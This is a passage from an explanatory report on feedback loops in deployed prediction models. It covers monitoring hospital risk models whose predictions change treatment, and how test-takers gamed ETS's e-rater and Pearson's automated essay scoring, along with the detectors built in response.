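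The first assumption, no unmeasured confounding, is the one that causal models also require. The predicted risk and any other recorded facts the analyst includes must together account for every important reason for treatment.

The second assumption allows hidden reasons for treatment but requires their effect to stay constant. Suppose anaesthetists ask patients about travel sickness, don't record the answer, and treat those who suffer from it. Of all patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% would feel sick without treatment, but only 25% of the untreated ones do. If this five-point gap stays constant, a rise from 25% to 35% among untreated patients means that the risk for the whole group has risen from 30% to 40%. The chart therefore understates the risk by five points but measures the change correctly.

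If anaesthetists start to rely more on travel sickness just as the risk rises, the gap might grow to ten points. The rate among untreated patients would then rise only to 30%, half the real change. In a simulation of such a coincidence, the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues think this is unlikely, because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model got worse. But a single event, such as a pandemic or a new guideline, could change both patients' risks and clinicians' habits.

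### Too much trust slows detection

Treated patients add no information to the chart, so it works less well when clinicians treat nearly everyone at high risk. Suppose 100 patients a month have a predicted risk of 80%. If clinicians treat half of them, the chart gains data from 50 untreated patients a month. If they treat 98, it gains data from only two a month and takes just over two years to reach 50.

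Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated clinicians who ignored the model, clinicians who treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, and clinicians who treated almost everyone above 50% and almost nobody below. When the true risk changed most among high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to detect the change if clinicians trusted the model more. When the risk changed equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference, because the change still showed in the outcomes of untreated low-risk patients. Ansari and colleagues point out that greater trust also makes ordinary accuracy figures more misleading, so hospitals most need the chart in the conditions where it works least well. They add that this kind of chart detects a change but doesn't measure its size.

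Retraining can also delay or prevent an alarm. In a simulation with a large change in risk, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. With a smaller change, the chart raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, because retraining often restored calibration before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger one. The analyst has to keep the patients used for retraining separate from those used for monitoring.

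The chart could also reveal some of the harm from retraining. In the TREWS example, a model refitted to all recent records predicts a 36% risk of septic shock for flagged patients, although 60% of those left untreated go into shock. The model looks perfectly calibrated in an ordinary check on all patients, but a chart of untreated patients would show the gap.

### A nausea calculator during Covid-19

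Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tried their chart on 2,434 surgical records from the University of California San Francisco. They trained a model on operations from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea or vomiting from facts known before surgery, such as age, sex and smoking. They counted patients who received at least two anti-sickness drugs as treated.

They fixed the model and started the chart in mid-December 2019. The chart began to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The team suggests that the hospital had changed how it gave anti-sickness drugs, that different kinds of patients were having surgery, or that the virus had affected patients' general health.

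They then tested a version that retrained after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Its AUC fell to 0.59 early in the pandemic and later recovered to 0.63. The chart detected no change in calibration.

This comparison is weaker evidence for retraining than it seems. Because the data were split, monitoring of the retrained model began only in October 2020, months after the apparent change in May. The chart also included fewer patients, so it was less likely to detect a problem. The retrained model's AUC was only 0.63, which means it ranked patients poorly even if its average predicted risks were right.

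The fixed model's alarm is also uncertain, because the team allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm and assumed no unmeasured confounding. If the hospital changed its use of anti-sickness drugs, it may have changed which patients went untreated, and that alone could trigger the alarm. The calculator was never in use, so the study shows how to monitor a model when treatment hides outcomes but doesn't test a feedback loop.

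### Adding noise to the predictions

The charts require the analyst to know how a model affects care. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) looked for a test that would work without this knowledge. Their example is a search engine that features results it predicts to be news. Featured results get more clicks, and the clicks raise the next prediction.

They add a small random amount of noise, ν, to each prediction before anyone sees it. The noise is unrelated to anything else about the case, so if it correlates with the model's next prediction, the published prediction must have affected the next one. If the effect is proportional, its size is

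- β = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν)

For example, a hospital might add two percentage points to the risk scores of a randomly chosen half of its patients and subtract two from the rest. If the first group's next scores are one point lower on average, β is −1/4, which suggests that higher scores prompt care that lowers later risk. The standard error of β is the standard deviation of the next scores divided by both the standard deviation of the noise, here two points, and the square root of the number of patients. If the next scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error is 0.05 with 10,000 patients but 0.25 with 400, as large as the effect itself. Adjusting for each patient's current score makes the estimate more precise.

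Wager and colleagues tested a more flexible version on search-engine logs with about 100,000 entries. They added artificial feedback to half of the entries, and the method recovered the feedback's general shape. The noise typically moved a 50% prediction by only about 2.5 percentage points.

The method detects effects on later predictions, so it would miss a treatment that prevents a readmission without changing any of the model's inputs. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a test of whether predictions change outcomes, which uses a set number of cases for an experiment and gives a yes-or-no answer. A hospital could repeat the test at intervals, but a "yes" would not show whether the model had also decayed.

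Adding noise to patients' risk scores means showing doctors numbers that the hospital knows are wrong. If the alert threshold is 50%, a patient with a score of 51% loses the alert when noise lowers the score by 2 percentage points. Wager and colleagues acknowledge that noise often has drawbacks. It may make a search engine's results slightly worse, but it could cause a patient to miss a treatment. Small amounts of noise mainly affect patients near the threshold, for whom the benefit of an alert is often least certain. A hospital can learn about those patients without using false scores by comparing people just above the threshold with people just below it.

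### Signals a hospital can collect

Before launch, a hospital can run the model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend this to measure local accuracy, differences between groups of patients, and the number of alerts to expect. The hospital can also record how often staff already treat the patients the model would flag. A silent run gives clean data only if no similar model is in use, because a live model affects the outcomes used to judge its replacement, as happened with SPARRA.

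After launch, the hospital needs to know whether care has changed. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates use of the model, the clinician's decision and the treatment the patient receives. For example, clinicians might open the scores of 80 out of 100 flagged patients and order follow-up for 60, of whom 40 attend. Counting orders would give a treatment rate of 60% instead of 40%.

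Treatment rates and patients' outcomes together can help explain why the rate on the dashboard is falling. Suppose the observed rate among flagged patients has dropped from 30% to 15%, and the number of flagged patients is the same.

| Follow-up of flagged patients | Readmissions among unflagged patients | Readmissions in the whole hospital | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | No change | Fall, but not on wards without the model | The care works |
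| No change | Rise | No change | The model flags the wrong patients |
| No change | Fall | Fall, including on wards without the model | Something else has lowered the risk |
| More | Rise | No change | The model ranks patients worse, or staff are neglecting unflagged patients |

In the third row, the model may still rank patients well but needs recalibration. The column on unflagged patients is useful because, as Ansari and colleagues show, treatment prompted by alerts doesn't change the negative predictive value if the model affects care only through alerts. That condition fails if clinicians worry less about a patient because no alert has appeared.

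*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also recommends tracking how many alerts appear, how quickly staff respond and how often they override the model. If overrides fall from 40% to 10%, the model may have improved, or staff may have stopped questioning it. Poursoltan and colleagues say close agreement with a model can reflect either. Where an override means no treatment, a very low override rate also leaves few new patients to add to a chart of untreated patients.

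A hospital needs a comparison group to tell whether the model caused a change in outcomes. A before-and-after comparison can mislead, since a hospital that launches a model after an unusually bad winter will probably improve anyway. As with sepsis alerts, a hospital can switch the model on in one ward after another, ideally in random order. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* finds only a handful of trials that do this or that randomise whole groups. One tested an early-warning system called CONCERN, and even in that trial other improvements in care may have contributed to the results.

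Retraining a model during an evaluation can also violate an assumption the evaluation depends on. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) notes that comparing patients on either side of a threshold normally assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. When a hospital retrains its model on earlier patients, their treatment can change later patients' scores, and therefore their care. Keeping the model fixed during the evaluation avoids this.

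### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

In the United States, developers can agree planned updates with the FDA in advance under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Under separate guidance on the whole life of an AI device, developers are expected to monitor performance after launch for problems such as drift, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The FDA has put this guidance on its B-list, the lower-priority list of documents to finalise. The agency is still seeking ideas. It has asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, as Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* reports, and in August the FDA (2026) asked about monitoring again in a discussion paper on generative AI. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring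 Infrastructure*, reports that the agency has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices and has now commissioned a system to track them after launch.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes how a hospital and its supplier could meet this requirement. The measures it suggests tracking include input drift, error rates, harm to patients and how often doctors override the system.

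Reporting guidelines offer little help with models in routine use. Poursoltan and colleagues list guidelines for developing and validating models (TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI), for early clinical tests (DECIDE-AI) and for randomised trials (SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI). None covers how to produce evidence outside trials, where a model's effects can alter the data. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* finds that studies of deployed models have no clear reporting standards and that many articles omit information about monitoring.

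Hospitals often do little monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. *Who moved my scan?* argues that the American and European systems concentrate on validation before launch, and that the cost of reassessment leads developers to avoid retraining. Without retraining, a model can't learn from records it has influenced, but it may become outdated.

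The criticism most relevant to feedback loops is that the rules should not centre on accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that models usually enter treatment protocols because they predicted well in validation studies, which don't test whether using the models helps patients. Five of the ten researchers behind the readmission study worked at the FDA, so some people there know the problem well.

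A rule based on accuracy could automate the cycle of refitting and lost alerts that Lenert and colleagues' argument implies for sepsis. Suppose an agreed change plan requires the developer to refit the model whenever the observed rate among flagged patients is ten points below the prediction. In the example where follow-up works, it would lower the observed rate enough to trigger a refit, and the patients could then lose their follow-up. To prevent this, the plan would have to require evidence that the usual-care risk has changed before any refit.

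## Essays written for the machine: ETS's e-rater

A testing company can have the same essay marked again, whereas a hospital can't find out what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US non-profit organisation, has compared human and machine scores on the same essays for more than 20 years. It runs the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, and TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. It also developed e-rater, one of the best-known automated essay scorers.

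### From essay to score

E-rater reduces an essay to about a dozen numbers, called features. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list them. They include counts of errors in grammar, usage and mechanics (such as punctuation), measures of organisation and development, sentence variety, average word length and the rarity of the vocabulary. To turn these into a score, ETS takes a sample of essays that trained raters have marked and uses linear regression to find the weights that bring this formula closest to the raters' scores:

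- predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a feature and each b is its weight. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) explains that ETS can use the same weights for many essay questions because the formula depends more on form than on content. This saves work, but a well-written memorised passage can then help with almost any question.

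ETS introduced e-rater to the GRE in 2008, alongside human raters. Under the "check score" rule that Wendler and Bridgeman describe, one person scores the essay and e-rater's score serves only as a check. If the two scores agree, the human score stands. If they differ, a second person scores the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. By 2020, ETS's website described a different rule, under which the final score is the average of the human and machine scores when they closely agree (quoted in Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, 2020). ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) mentions e-rater's score but does not explain how ETS combines it with a human one.

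The rule determines how much a candidate can gain by fooling e-rater. If an essay deserves a 3 but e-rater gives it a 4, averaging with a human 3 produces 3.5, provided ETS counts a one-point difference as close agreement. The check-score rule nearly removes this gain. Suppose human raters give the essay a 3 in 60% of readings, a 2 in 20% and a 4 in 20%. If the first rater gives a 4, that agrees with e-rater and the 4 stands, while a 2 or 3 leads to a second reading. The final score averages 3.1, compared with 3.0 if e-rater had also given a 3. E-rater can slightly influence final scores even when ETS never averages its score with a human one.

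### Why length works until people aim at it

E-rater's features are proxies, none of which measures the quality of an argument directly. They predict human scores because good writers tend to share other habits, such as writing more in the time allowed. Perelman compares such proxies to full bookshelves, which usually indicate a well-read owner, although anyone can buy books by the foot.

Length enters e-rater's formula through two features. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, define organisation as the logarithm of the number of discourse units, which are roughly the sections of an argument, and development as the logarithm of their average length. In an essay with n units and L words, the two features add up to

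- log n + log(L/n) = log L

Writing more therefore raises organisation, development or both, whatever the words mean. Adding a second essay of the same shape to the first leaves development unchanged and raises organisation by log 2, or 0.69. The human-written essays in Zhong and colleagues' sample had an average organisation value of 2.11, or about eight units, so doubling a typical essay would take it to about 16 units.

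In a simplified example, there are 100 students at each of three skill levels. Human raters ignore padding, but the automated scorer uses only length. In response, half of the students at level 3 learn to pad their essays from 300 to 400 words.

| Essay length | Writers before | Average human score | Writers after | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 100 at level 3 | 3.0 | 50 at level 3 | 3.0 |
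| 400 words | 100 at level 4 | 4.0 | 100 at level 4, 50 at level 3 | 3.7 |
| 500 words | 100 at level 5 | 5.0 | 100 at level 5 | 5.0 |

The original scorer gives the padders a 4. If the company retrains it on the new essays, every 400-word essay gets 3.7, so the padders keep most of their gain and the students at level 4, who changed nothing, lose 0.3 points. Those students now have a reason to pad too. A real scorer also uses other features, which may distinguish the two groups, but only if the padders haven't learned to imitate those as well.

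### Experts and a nonsense generator

ETS researchers were among the first to test how easily people could fool e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited specialists in writing, linguistics, testing and software to write essays that they expected e-rater to score too high or too low. Wendler and Bridgeman report that the specialists succeeded with 26 of 30 essays meant to score too high, but only 10 of 24 meant to score too low. According to a bibliography from NCTE, a US association of English teachers, human readers came within one point of each other on 92% of the essays, and e-rater came within one point of the readers on 65%. The 65% figure does not describe ordinary essays, because the specialists were trying to cause disagreement.

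Repeating the same paragraphs several times was one of the most successful tricks. ETS later added flags that send such essays to human raters. Powers and colleagues warned only that e-rater might fail if it were the only scorer in an important test.

Rare vocabulary was harder to exploit, at least in small amounts. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

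Perelman, a retired director of university writing programmes, ran a much more extreme test. In 2014 he and three undergraduates spent four weeks writing the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of rare words, such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." He submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's paid practice website, where e-rater gave every one at least 4 out of 6, and 16 of them a 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman had made the longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter ones, and this doubling raises the organisation feature.

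These scores describe e-rater working alone. In the real GRE, a human rater would have seen the nonsense at once, and the disagreement with e-rater would have brought in a second human rater.

### A filter for one kind of nonsense

In ETS's reply, Cahill and colleagues generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, was somewhat stricter but still scored the essays much higher than they deserved.

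The team then trained a classifier on e-rater's own features to tell BABEL essays from essays that candidates had written in good faith. In a test on 41,260 essays, it made no mistakes. The task was fairly easy, because the vocabulary in BABEL essays was so rare that its range did not overlap with that of real essays. Unusually rare words raised the total when e-rater added up the features, whereas the classifier could learn that hardly any candidate uses such words.

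Cahill and colleagues also ran the filter on 434,656 essays from real tests. They report in the abstract that it flagged 76, but that is the figure for one of the five tasks, and the counts for all five add up to 90. Either way, that is about one essay in 5,000. Human raters had given 89 of the 90 a score of 1 or less or marked them as impossible to score.

The researchers warn that the filter covers only one strategy, and that a text with a little nonsense among reasonable sentences may be harder to identify. Perelman says the filter addresses a problem that doesn't exist, because no candidate could run BABEL in an exam room. He worries instead about students who memorise long words and inflate their sentences, and the filter's perfect result on BABEL essays is no evidence that it would catch them.

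### What real candidates did

Differences between groups are the best evidence that real candidates write in ways e-rater overvalues. In 2012 Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared human and machine scores by gender, ethnicity and country. For most groups the averages were almost identical, but on one GRE essay task e-rater scored candidates from mainland China 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. According to Perelman, e-rater gave African American candidates lower scores than human raters did.

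Bridgeman and colleagues suggested that coaching schools in mainland China had taught candidates to memorise long passages. A human rater may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic, while e-rater rewards its correct grammar and clear structure. Perelman proposes another cause, that e-rater misses many wrong or absent articles ("a" and "the"), a common difficulty for Mandarin speakers. But Wendler and Bridgeman report no such gap for Taiwan, where Mandarin is also spoken. This makes coaching a more plausible main cause than missed articles, although schooling and who takes the GRE also differ between the two places. A follow-up study by ETS researchers found that e-rater was too lenient on grammar, overvalued long essays and sometimes undervalued content.

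Memorised text need not be a whole passage. TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes*, a post on a teacher's blog, describes how tutors give students sentences with a gap for the topic, such as "To begin with, ___ can improve our overall physical condition." A second, fully memorised sentence follows. By the blog's estimate, a student who does this twice has 15% to 20% of an essay in perfect English. Researchers call such reusable wording "shell" language. In 2013 Bejar and colleagues studied it in GRE essays and found, according to TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, that human raters treated it neutrally while e-rater might be overscoring it. (The Pearson Test of English, a rival exam, has had its own trouble with memorised templates.)

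ETS also developed variants of its questions that ask about one specific aspect of a topic, partly because candidates were reciting prepared answers that fitted the general version.

So candidates did use memorised text, and e-rater probably scored it too highly, but it is much less certain that e-rater caused them to use it. Under the check-score rule, a GRE candidate had little to gain from a higher e-rater score, and memorising text also saves time and avoids errors that human raters would notice. Coached writing is also older than e-rater. Perelman cites a 1983 report from Brooklyn College, where human readers found a batch of placement essays that repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in every paragraph.

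ETS later began averaging the machine and human scores, which offers a way to test whether coaches were teaching students to write for e-rater. If they were, the gap between the two scores should have widened after the change, especially where coaching is common. ETS has the scores needed to check this.

### Essays written by AI

Chatbots can now supply polished language without any memorising. Zhong and colleagues, most of them at ETS, had ten language models write 2,000 essays of about 500 words on two GRE questions. Professional GRE raters marked them without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and e-rater scored the same essays. For five of the models, the average scores were:

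| Model | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave higher average scores than the human raters did to essays from all ten models. The difference was largest for Llama 1, whose essays the human raters considered seriously flawed. By e-rater's measures, GPT-4o's essays had about half as many errors in mechanics and usage as a sample of essays people wrote for the GRE in 2021. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains that e-rater learned its weights from essays by human writers, among whom clean language usually went with better reasoning. AI-written essays can have clean language without better reasoning.

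The models date from 2023 and 2024, and there are now much stronger ones. If the newer models write better arguments, human raters may give their essays higher scores, closer to e-rater's, which can't go above 6. The gap between human and e-rater scores would then shrink even if e-rater had not become better at judging arguments.

Hao recommends giving less weight to surface features and screening for AI-written text where a test forbids it. Zhong and colleagues found that a classifier based on e-rater's features was 99% accurate at separating GPT-4o's essays from human ones, but they expect lower accuracy when people revise the text. Even the original result implies that the classifier wrongly flags about 1% of human essays, which would cause trouble on a large scale. If 2,000 of 100,000 candidates used GPT-4o, it would catch about 1,970 of them and also flag 980 people who had written their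 own essays, a third of everyone flagged.

Replacing e-rater with a language model might not solve the problem. The model scores an essay using the text and a marking guide, without a fixed list of features. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) finds that these models differ from human raters in consistent ways, including a tendency to mark too strictly, and recommends correcting them with a small set of human-marked essays. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution* (2026) suggests that a correction from one setting may not suit another.

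Neither result shows whether these scorers favour AI-written text, and the proposed correction could even create such a bias. If a scorer grades students' own writing half a point too low but AI-written essays accurately, calibrating it on students' writing will add half a point to every score and leave AI-written essays half a point too high.

### An outside change that could become a loop

Students would have chatbots even if ETS didn't use e-rater, and they also use them to write for human teachers. The mismatch that Zhong and colleagues measured is therefore external drift, like the effect of Covid-19 on sepsis alerts. The essays in their study came from an experiment, so it can't show how many candidates submit AI-written text or why.

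For this to become a feedback loop, e-rater's scores would have to influence how people use AI, and ETS would have to use the resulting essays to evaluate or retrain the scorer. For example, a student who can submit drafts to e-rater might ask a chatbot for several versions and keep the one with the highest score. TOEFL Resources reports that ETS licensed e-rater to KMF, a Chinese test-preparation site where students can practise with it cheaply. If that is correct, students can check which drafts score well instead of guessing.

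The second step depends on which essays ETS collects. Hao considers the problem most relevant to unsupervised writing, since supervisors can restrict access to AI during a test. Essays from classrooms are therefore riskier training data than essays from test centres. The GRE's software has no spelling or grammar checker, but candidates can also take the test at home on their own computers, where restrictions may be harder to enforce.

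Retraining e-rater on essays that include undetected AI text would probably reduce the weight on correct grammar, because human raters would have given ordinary scores to many grammatically flawless essays. The lower weight might be a sensible correction for the new mix of essays, but it would also reduce the reward for people who learned to write correctly without help.

### A second score for the same essay

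ETS can monitor all of this by giving essays to a human rater and subtracting the human scores from e-rater's. The closest hospital equivalent is chart review, which can correct a doubtful diagnosis but can't establish what a patient's outcome would have been without treatment.

The average difference could go on a control chart. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average over 400 essays has a standard error of 0.04, so a rise of 0.2 would be easy to detect. The chart needs separate lines for different groups of candidates. If e-rater overscored a group making up 10% of candidates by 0.6 points and scored everyone else correctly, the overall average would rise by only 0.06.

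The gap can also change because of the candidates or the raters. Barkaoui and Woodworth compared e-rater's scores with human ratings of 192 essays that 48 learners wrote before and after a period of English study. The link between e-rater's scores and some of the ratings tended to be stronger after the course, so a change in candidates' level of English could move the gap without any gaming. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) describes ETS's evaluation of e-rater as a possible fixed standard for checking whether human scoring stays stable over time. If human scores rise while e-rater's don't, raters may have become more generous, or candidates may have improved in ways e-rater can't measure. Mixing some old essays into the raters' work would help distinguish the two, because raters who had become more generous would also score the old essays higher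 than before.

The second score applies only to the essay the student submitted, so ETS can measure how much e-rater overvalues a memorised passage but not how much better she might have written without it.

### When raters learn to agree with the machine

The check works only if the human score is independent. Raters who see e-rater's score first may move towards it. Raters may also learn to predict e-rater's score, since ETS uses it as a quality control on human scoring. If supervisors retrain raters whose scores often differ from e-rater's, those who mark down memorised text could learn to stop. These effects are possible but unobserved, as the studies of e-rater don't measure how far its scores influence raters.

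A short calculation shows what such influence would do. Let h be the score a rater would give independently, m the machine's score, and w the share of the distance that the rater moves towards the machine. Then:

- recorded human score = (1 − w)h + wm
- visible gap = (1 − w)(m − h)

If an essay deserves a 3 but e-rater gives it a 4, a rater who moves halfway toward the machine's score records 3.5 on average, so the visible gap is 0.5 when the real error is 1. If ETS retrains the scorer on the recorded scores, and the features can identify essays of this kind, the error shrinks to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Retraining still corrects the error, but more slowly. If raters move 90% of the way (w = 0.9), the first visible gap is 0.1, and the real error is still 0.59 after five rounds of retraining. If raters copy the machine completely, there is no visible gap and the error never shrinks.

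Independent raters also have faults. Aull (2024), in *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*, cites research showing that raters tend to undervalue essays in non-standard English even when the content is equivalent, and argues that automated scoring could help reduce this bias. Moving scores somewhat closer to those of a well-designed machine might therefore make them fairer. But to judge whether it had, ETS would need to compare the results with scores from people who had not seen the machine's marks.

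The safest arrangement is to draw essays at random and give them to raters who don't see e-rater's score and aren't assessed on whether they agree with it. Without random selection, ETS's raters mainly get essays that already look suspicious, because they were flagged or their scores disagreed. A memorised essay that both e-rater and a hurried first rater score as a 4 would never get a second reading.

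## Memorised templates in the Pearson Test of English

Until August 2025, software was usually the only marker of essays in the Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE), so if it overrated a memorised essay, there was usually no human rater to correct the score. Pearson, a British education company, launched the test in 2009. Candidates take it on a computer in about two hours and get a score from 10 to 90. Pearson (2025) reports that more than 3,500 institutions rely on it, and Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom use it for visas. *Test Taker Perspectives* (Barrow, 2025) reports a survey of 663 test takers, conducted for Pearson, in which 36% gave study as their reason for wanting to take the test and 34% gave permanent residency.

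The test includes one essay, which counts for about 7% of the overall score but 31% of the writing score, according to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*. Some institutions set a separate minimum for writing, so a candidate who scores zero on the essay can lose a university place.

### An essay with gaps

Candidates have 20 minutes to argue a position in 200 to 300 words. Pearson draws on a large pool of questions, so memorising an essay for each one is impractical. A template is a memorised essay with gaps for the topic, and it fits almost any question. It is an extreme form of what ETS researchers call shell language.

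Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, reproduce a template they found online. A candidate using it opens with a huge rise in the number of people who believe ___, mentions that many find this worrying, and disagrees. The candidate then argues that ___ contributes to ___ and has many other advantages, which make people more productive and teach them perseverance, and concludes that nobody can ignore the benefits of ___. The fixed wording is about 225 words, so the essay is long enough before the candidate fills any of the four gaps.

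In Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*, an essay can earn 26 points: 6 for content, 6 for structure and coherence, 6 for range of language, and 2 each for length, grammar, vocabulary and spelling. The guide rewards varied connectives and a broad vocabulary, and the template has plenty of both. Its grammar is mostly correct, apart from a couple of slips that every user presumably copies. An essay with 0 for content gets 0 overall, but one with a single content point can also earn the other 20, and memorised text can help with nearly all of those. An essay built on the template might earn 1 point for content and 15 of the other 20 if nobody recognises it, but if someone does, Pearson can give it 0 for content and therefore 0 overall.

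Test-takers also use essay templates when people do the scoring. In *Test-takers have a say* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2023), ten of 16 interviewees described templates for AI-scored tests, and eight did so for human-scored tests. In the study's late-2022 survey, 55% of those who had taken an AI-scored test admitted using some strategy to raise their score, compared with 7% for human-scored tests. But at most 37 respondents had taken an AI-scored test, and the strategies included speaking tricks such as never pausing.

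Candidates and coaches also learn from the scores. One interviewee, an English tutor, regularly sat the tests to check whether the strategies worked. For *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices*, Knoch, Huisman and colleagues (2020) interviewed 60 people who had taken PTE more than once and found that they changed their preparation according to their previous results. Some of what candidates learn is wrong. In *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, Hughes and Clesham (2024) describe candidates who speak robotically or imitate a British accent because someone told them the machine would score it higher. A scorer can therefore change how people prepare even when they misunderstand how it works.

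### Counting the words a candidate wrote

From the start, Pearson gave zero to essays that were completely off topic, which also caught crude templates. Later templates looked more relevant to the essay topic. In 2022 Pearson added a detector that scores each essay between 0 and 1 for signs of memorised text. If this score is above a set threshold, the essay gets zero.

Samant and colleagues, most of them at Pearson, explain how such a detector works:

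1. Staff keep a list of known templates, cut into pieces because candidates mix parts of several.
2. A program compares short runs of words in the essay with runs in the templates and in the question, allowing for small changes.
3. It counts the words that match no template, the words that match no part of the question, and the words that match neither. It also expresses each count as a percentage of the essay.
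4. A random forest uses these six numbers to estimate how likely it is that the essay relies heavily on templates, and flags it if the estimate is high enough.

The words that match neither a known template nor the question are the best indication of what the candidate wrote unaided. If 200 words of a 250-word essay come from a known template and 20 repeat the question, 30 words remain, or 12%. If the template is not on the list, the same essay seems to contain 230 original words. Adding the template to the list corrects the count without retraining the model. Samant and colleagues chose this design because a model trained directly on the wording of essays tends to learn the templates in its training data and miss new ones.

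They had 319 essays, which specialists had labelled as showing little or no template use, some, or a lot. They trained the detector on 213 of them to separate essays with a lot of template use from the rest, and tested it on the remaining 106. It flagged 32 of the 55 test essays with heavy template use and none of the other 51. Its precision (positive predictive value) was therefore 100%, and its recall (sensitivity) was 58.2%. Some of the essays it missed used templates that were not on the list. For others, the human raters were stricter than the detector.

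The detector's perfect precision was measured on a small sample in which more than half of the essays were heavily templated. It wrongly flagged none of 51 essays, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and that 500 of 10,000 candidates rely heavily on templates. The detector would catch about 291 of them and give zero to 95 others, so its precision would be 75%. Pearson has staff check a sample of flagged essays before choosing a threshold, which should reveal a problem on that scale.

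### Why raters miss a template the first time

The specialists' labels are uncertain too. In a separate set of 4,000 essays, two raters each decided whether an essay used a template, and they agreed on 77% of them. Each flagged about 71% of the essays, so they would have agreed on 59% by chance. Kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.446. Samant and colleagues don't say how they chose the essays, so the 71% can't be used to estimate how many candidates use templates. The training essays had only one label each, and the original agreement figures for that set had been lost because of Pearson's data retention rules.

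Many disagreements concern essays that mix memorised and original writing. Others depend on what a rater has already read. A template makes sense as English, unlike BABEL's nonsense, so a rater who meets one for the first time tends to give the candidate the benefit of the doubt. The rater recognises the template only after seeing nearly identical sentences several times, and by then the earlier essays already have their labels.

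This makes automatic retraining risky. When a new template starts to circulate, the first essays that use it will often get the label "no template", and a detector retrained on them would learn to accept it. A program that compares thousands of essays at once can find the repeated wording sooner than any single rater.

Hughes and Clesham report a larger check of the detector, on 2,000 randomly chosen essays. Two raters who couldn't see its scores agreed on 1,530. Of those, the detector had flagged 16 (1%) that both raters had passed. Reviewers then found large amounts of known template text in all 16 and concluded that the detector had been right each time. That is plausible, given how easily raters miss unfamiliar templates. But this second review was apparently not blind, and the calculation left out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.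 The 1% is also not a false positive rate, because its denominator includes essays that both raters flagged.

### Release, adaptation and the next release

After Pearson released the first detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Candidates might have stopped using templates, or they might have switched to templates that weren't on the list. It is similarly hard for a hospital to interpret the change when fewer flagged patients than before have the predicted outcome.

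Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 candidates use templates heavily, and that the detector catches 60% of essays based on a listed template but none based on a new one.

| | Essays from listed templates | Essays from new templates | Flagged with the old list | Flagged with an updated list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after release | 200 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Half the users give up templates | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
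| Half the users switch to new templates | 100 | 100 | 60 | 120 |

The old list gives the same result in the last two rows, but Pearson can tell the two cases apart by rereading the essays. Samant and colleagues inspected recent essays and followed social media, where influencers were telling candidates that the "algorithm had changed" and that Pearson had banned templates. Both sources confirmed their suspicion that candidates had switched.

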